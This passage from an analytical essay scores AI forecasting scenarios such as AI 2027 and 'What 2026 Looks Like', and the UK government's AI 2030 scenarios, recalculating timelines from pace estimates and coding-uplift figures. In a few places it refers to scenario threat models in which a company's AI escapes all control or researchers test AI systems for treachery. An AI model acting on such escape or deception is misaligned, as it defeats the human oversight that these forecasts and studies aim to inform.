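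Their overall figure was about 65 per cent. They averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. That is sensible, but the choice of method affects the score. Different averages of the categories ranged from 58 to 66 per cent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

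In July 2026 the authors raised the figure to about 75 per cent, and in August AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90. Part of the rise is real, because revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had roughly caught up, but part may come from a change in method. The August grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 computing predictions. Comparing the February and August figures therefore doesn't show how much progress sped up.

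### Stretching the calendar

A pace gives a new date for any event in the story:

new date = start + (date in the story − start) / pace

At 75 per cent, an event placed 24 months after the story's start in April 2025 arrives after 24 / 0.75 = 32 months, which moves it from April 2027 to December 2027. At 58 per cent it would take 41 months and at 84 per cent 29 months, so the choice of average alone can move the date by a year.

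AI Futures Project applies the formula to the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the story, this AI arrives around the start of 2027, and the formula moves it to mid-2027. The story also has AI progress from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The February grading stretched that progression to run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, AI Futures Project shifted the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

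The political calendar stays fixed when a scenario's timeline is stretched. In *AI 2027*, the committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4 in October 2027, 30 months into the story and a year before an American presidential election. At 75 per cent pace the decision falls in August 2028, in the middle of the campaign. At 65 per cent it falls in February 2029, just after a new president takes office. The decision-makers and their incentives would be different, so the planner has to rewrite the episode, not just change its date.

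Some predictions can't be assigned a pace because the event may never happen. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but AI Futures Project reports no sign of this. The group calls its prediction about public attention to AI its biggest error because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no change, but it now doubts that this was the right survey.

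They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and put the actual lead at zero to two months. In his exchange with Vitalik Buterin, Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. So far they have, which weakens one of the story's reasons for expecting a single company's AI to escape all control, but the average pace of 75 per cent does not reflect this.

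The largest capability claim for 2026 is that, on the model's central path, the 80 per cent time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. METR measured about 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. Reaching 120 hours from there takes 5.3 doublings, about one every six weeks. Developers have released stronger models since, but METR's tests could not measure horizons anywhere near 120 hours, so the claim may never be clearly scored. A pace close to 1 for 2025 is little evidence about 2026, because the predicted curve gets steeper.

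### Other scorers

In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events were running about one month behind the scenario, but noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by a consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors, sorts 53 predictions by status. By April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as showing only early signs and 9 as not yet testable.

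The tracker's author reports that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 per cent, were at least on track. Excluding the 22 without a firm verdict would raise the share to 27 of 31, or 87 per cent. The author also writes that most capability predictions were behind, but the table lists only four predictions of any kind as behind, so some of the slow ones must be under "early signs". The author also checks the grades against those of AI Futures Project, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

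The tracker's most useful finding is that some risks arrived earlier than the scenario predicted. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself, an ability the scenario gives to Agent-2 in early 2027. Planners who had assumed that every development would take a third longer than in the scenario would have prepared for this one far too late.

Forecasters who wrote no story made similar mistakes. In a survey about AI in 2025, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. Their forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. Writing a narrative therefore probably did not cause the overestimate on the programming test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting gives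 forecasters as a group little reason to change their views.

### What 2026 Looks Like, claim by claim

The period covered by Kokotajlo's earlier scenario is now almost over. The table draws on *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Kokotajlo's conversation with Collier in early 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

| Claim, with its year in the story | What happened | Direction | Date |
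|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue covers the cost of training within about a year (2023) | OpenAI ended 2023 with annualised revenue of over $2 billion | Right | Right |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China (2024) | It did so in late 2022 | Right | Over a year too late |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | The shortage got worse | Wrong | – |
| AI propaganda spreads and the internet splits into ideological camps (2024 to 2026) | Much less than he feared, though the effect is hard to measure | Mostly wrong | – |
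| Developers let models work longer before answering instead of making them bigger (2025) | Reasoning models and agents did this | Right | Right |
| Agents learn by playing games such as Diplomacy (2025) | They learned from problems in mathematics, coding and web research | Right result, wrong route | Right |
| Safety researchers tempt AI systems into treachery and argue over the results (2025) | They did both | Right | Right |
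| AI assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly (2026) | Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions | Right, but too low | Right |

The claims were less accurate for years further ahead. Of those the reviewer extracted, 7 of 9 were totally correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Of the 16 claims across the three years that were not totally correct, 9 were partly right and 7 were wrong, though the post's own totals don't match its rows. The claims about technology were more accurate than those about society, and where Kokotajlo was wrong about capabilities, he tended to underestimate them.

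The reviewer also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). Every claim that turned out plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's worst mistakes were in his riskier predictions. His claims averaged about 1.4 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 0.82 for those of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov in an earlier study. The comparison favors Kokotajlo because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average.

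These grades are rough. The reviewer picked out the claims in 2025, after the events, spent about an hour judging them mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland. Reviewers also disagree. One of the claims the reviewer found most impressive was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier said that developers did train some bigger ones.

### The British government's two attempts

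The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the scenarios that officials wrote quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office published their replacement in June 2026. The original scenarios had no probabilities, so nobody can grade them as forecasts, but a scorer can still check whether events stayed within their range and what the office changed in the replacement.

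| | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest capability in 2030 | AI that answers requests under human oversight | AI that automates many digital tasks |
| Highest capability in 2030 | An early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself | AI that outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Mostly favourable futures | Left out on purpose | One added for balance |
| High capability with low use | One scenario | None |

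AI passed the lowest level on the first capability scale more than four years before the scenarios' end date. The Government Office for Science notes that by 2026, chatbots had become agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A department that used *AI Disappoints*, the 2023 scenario with the lowest capability, as its cautious case was planning for a future that was no longer possible, at least in terms of capability.

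The first set did well on its firmer trends. Its writers expected models to keep improving, companies to build AI into more services, and a few large firms to stay at the frontier, and the 2026 set still describes the market that way. They anticipated China's rise less well. Their scale for access to AI ran from big technology companies to start-ups and open-source developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost far less to train than its Western competitors, and China went on to lead in open-weight models. The 2023 scenario *AI 'Wild West'* came closest, with authoritarian states among the many owners of AI systems, but those systems were only moderately capable. The 2026 introduction also lists the American government's turn from safety to growth among the changes since 2023.

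One revision weakened the set by removing *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. A ministry can start from that scenario if it wants to add the missing future, in which AI is capable but adoption is low.

### Why the AI Futures dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their estimate of how much AI helps researchers fell in 2025, when the randomised trial mentioned earlier found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Their first model gave December 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best programmers, but Lifland distrusted it from the start and chose 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

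In spring 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo each moved their median forecast for the automated coder earlier by about a year and a half. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's enlarged test suite, which gave a shorter doubling time, as one reason. Some of the change therefore came from better measurement of old models rather than from new ones.

The August update made the dates slightly earlier and added two ways of estimating them, from revenue and from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is 2 today, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

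log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | April 2030 |

One reader objected that a speed-up, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without programmers. If every project still needs a person for one essential decision, uplift could pass 20 and a company without programmers still couldn't finish a project. The full model partly addresses this by estimating when AI can do the whole range of coding tasks, but measuring uplift can't confirm that estimate.

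All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement justifies only some added confidence, because the same people chose the inputs to each method and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Kokotajlo also counts the 75 per cent pace of *AI 2027* as evidence, and moved his date one month earlier because of it.

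Future scorers will also have to account for a change in what the authors forecast. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas some earlier dates may have allowed for delays. If a government slows AI down, a missed date will no longer count against the authors. They have a good reason for the change, the same one the British office had for leaving policy out of its scenarios, but scorers shouldn't put the old and new dates on one line without a note.

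### What a good score is worth

People heard about *What 2026 Looks Like* largely because it turned out well. Suppose 20 people each publish a detailed scenario, and each has a 10 per cent chance of looking impressive five years later by luck. The chance that at least one looks impressive is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. People will read that scenario and not the others. The failures are easy to find if you look. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of the year, and marks it mostly false. It also lists a 60 per cent forecast that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025.

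*AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was famous before most of its predictions came due. But Kokotajlo led both projects, and Lifland helped grade both. Scott Alexander, who wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions, is a co-author of *AI 2027*. Two good scores are decent evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts AI well. They are much weaker evidence that writing scenarios one year at a time works, since nobody knows how well he would have done with an ordinary list of forecasts, or how well other people would do with his method.

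Kokotajlo thinks the first scenario's record should raise confidence in the second, but only somewhat. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological changes, including new AI system designs and an explosion in the pace of research. Up to the end of 2026 it mostly extends existing trends, which many of its critics also expected to continue. The post on Second Thoughts argues that forecasters who expect explosive progress and those who expect a slower, messier course will make similar predictions until a strong form of AGI arrives. Lifland disagrees and expects useful evidence sooner, though he worries that people will overlook it.

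The end of 2027 should provide a test of the AI 2027 scenario against a critic's forecast. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by then. That conflicts with the scenario even if events move at only 75 or 65 per cent of its pace. At 75 per cent, the world would have reached the story's late April 2027, after the arrival of Agent-3, which outperforms the best programmers. At 65 per cent, it would have reached mid-January 2027, when Agent-2 triples the speed of research.
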